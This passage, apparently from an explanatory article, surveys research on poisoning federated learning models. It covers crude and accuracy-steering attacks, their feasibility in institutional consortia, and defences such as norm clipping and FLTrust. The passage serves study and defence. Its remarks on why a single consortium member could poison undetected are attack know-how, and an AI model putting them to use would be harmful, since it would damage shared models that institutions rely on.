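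Crude attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the sign of an honest update, were also among the most damaging in the benchmark. On average across its settings, they did as much harm as many sophisticated methods. An attacker who only wants to ruin a model needs much less knowledge than one who wants to bring its accuracy to a chosen level. Raj and colleagues note that robustness studies differ so much in their datasets, attacks and measures that it is hard to verify how relevant they are to real systems.

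### Consortia of institutions

A consortium meets most of the attacks' technical conditions. Every member takes part in every round and receives every global model. If there are ten members, a single attacker makes up 10% of the participants and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical here. An outsider would have to break into a bank's or hospital's computers and keep access throughout training, which is harder than stealing data once. Institutions have professionally maintained software, and a member that cheated would risk being sued for breach of contract. Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinated attacks on several institutions are unrealistic, although most of their experiments simulate this kind of system.

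These arguments are strongest against outsiders. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that an attack would need several members to collude or one to hack the others, but in a small consortium a single dishonest member already has the share that the FedSA experiments assume. Members may also be competitors, as banks are. A contract deters cheating only if somebody can detect and trace it, and secure aggregation would hide which member sent the false updates. The attacker's main technical difficulty would be that its data may not represent the other members' data. A model that is 80% accurate on one bank's customers may be more or less accurate on everybody else's, so the attacker could miss its target without knowing.

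Ordinary customers are a much smaller threat. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions and let some of their customers supply false data. The attacks had almost no effect even with plain averaging, whether the malicious customers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. A steering attack also requires choosing an institution's update directly, which customers can't do.

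### Protections and real cases

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated learning applications used in practice, citing systems from Google, Apple, IBM and WeBank. More complex rules are harder to adopt partly because they require more computation. Multi-Krum, for example, compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients. Norm clipping takes hardly more computation than averaging, and the operator can combine it with checks that each client is a genuine device running the genuine app.

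FLTrust was the most reliable defence in Mouri and colleagues' tests, but accuracy on Purchase fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when they made the server's clean dataset less balanced. An operator that uses FLTrust with a badly chosen dataset could therefore lose more accuracy than an accuracy-control attacker would aim to remove.

All published evidence for accuracy control comes from simulations. Real cases would be hard to recognise because the model would still work. The owner would look for an attack only after suspecting one, and could prove it only if they had kept the individual updates.
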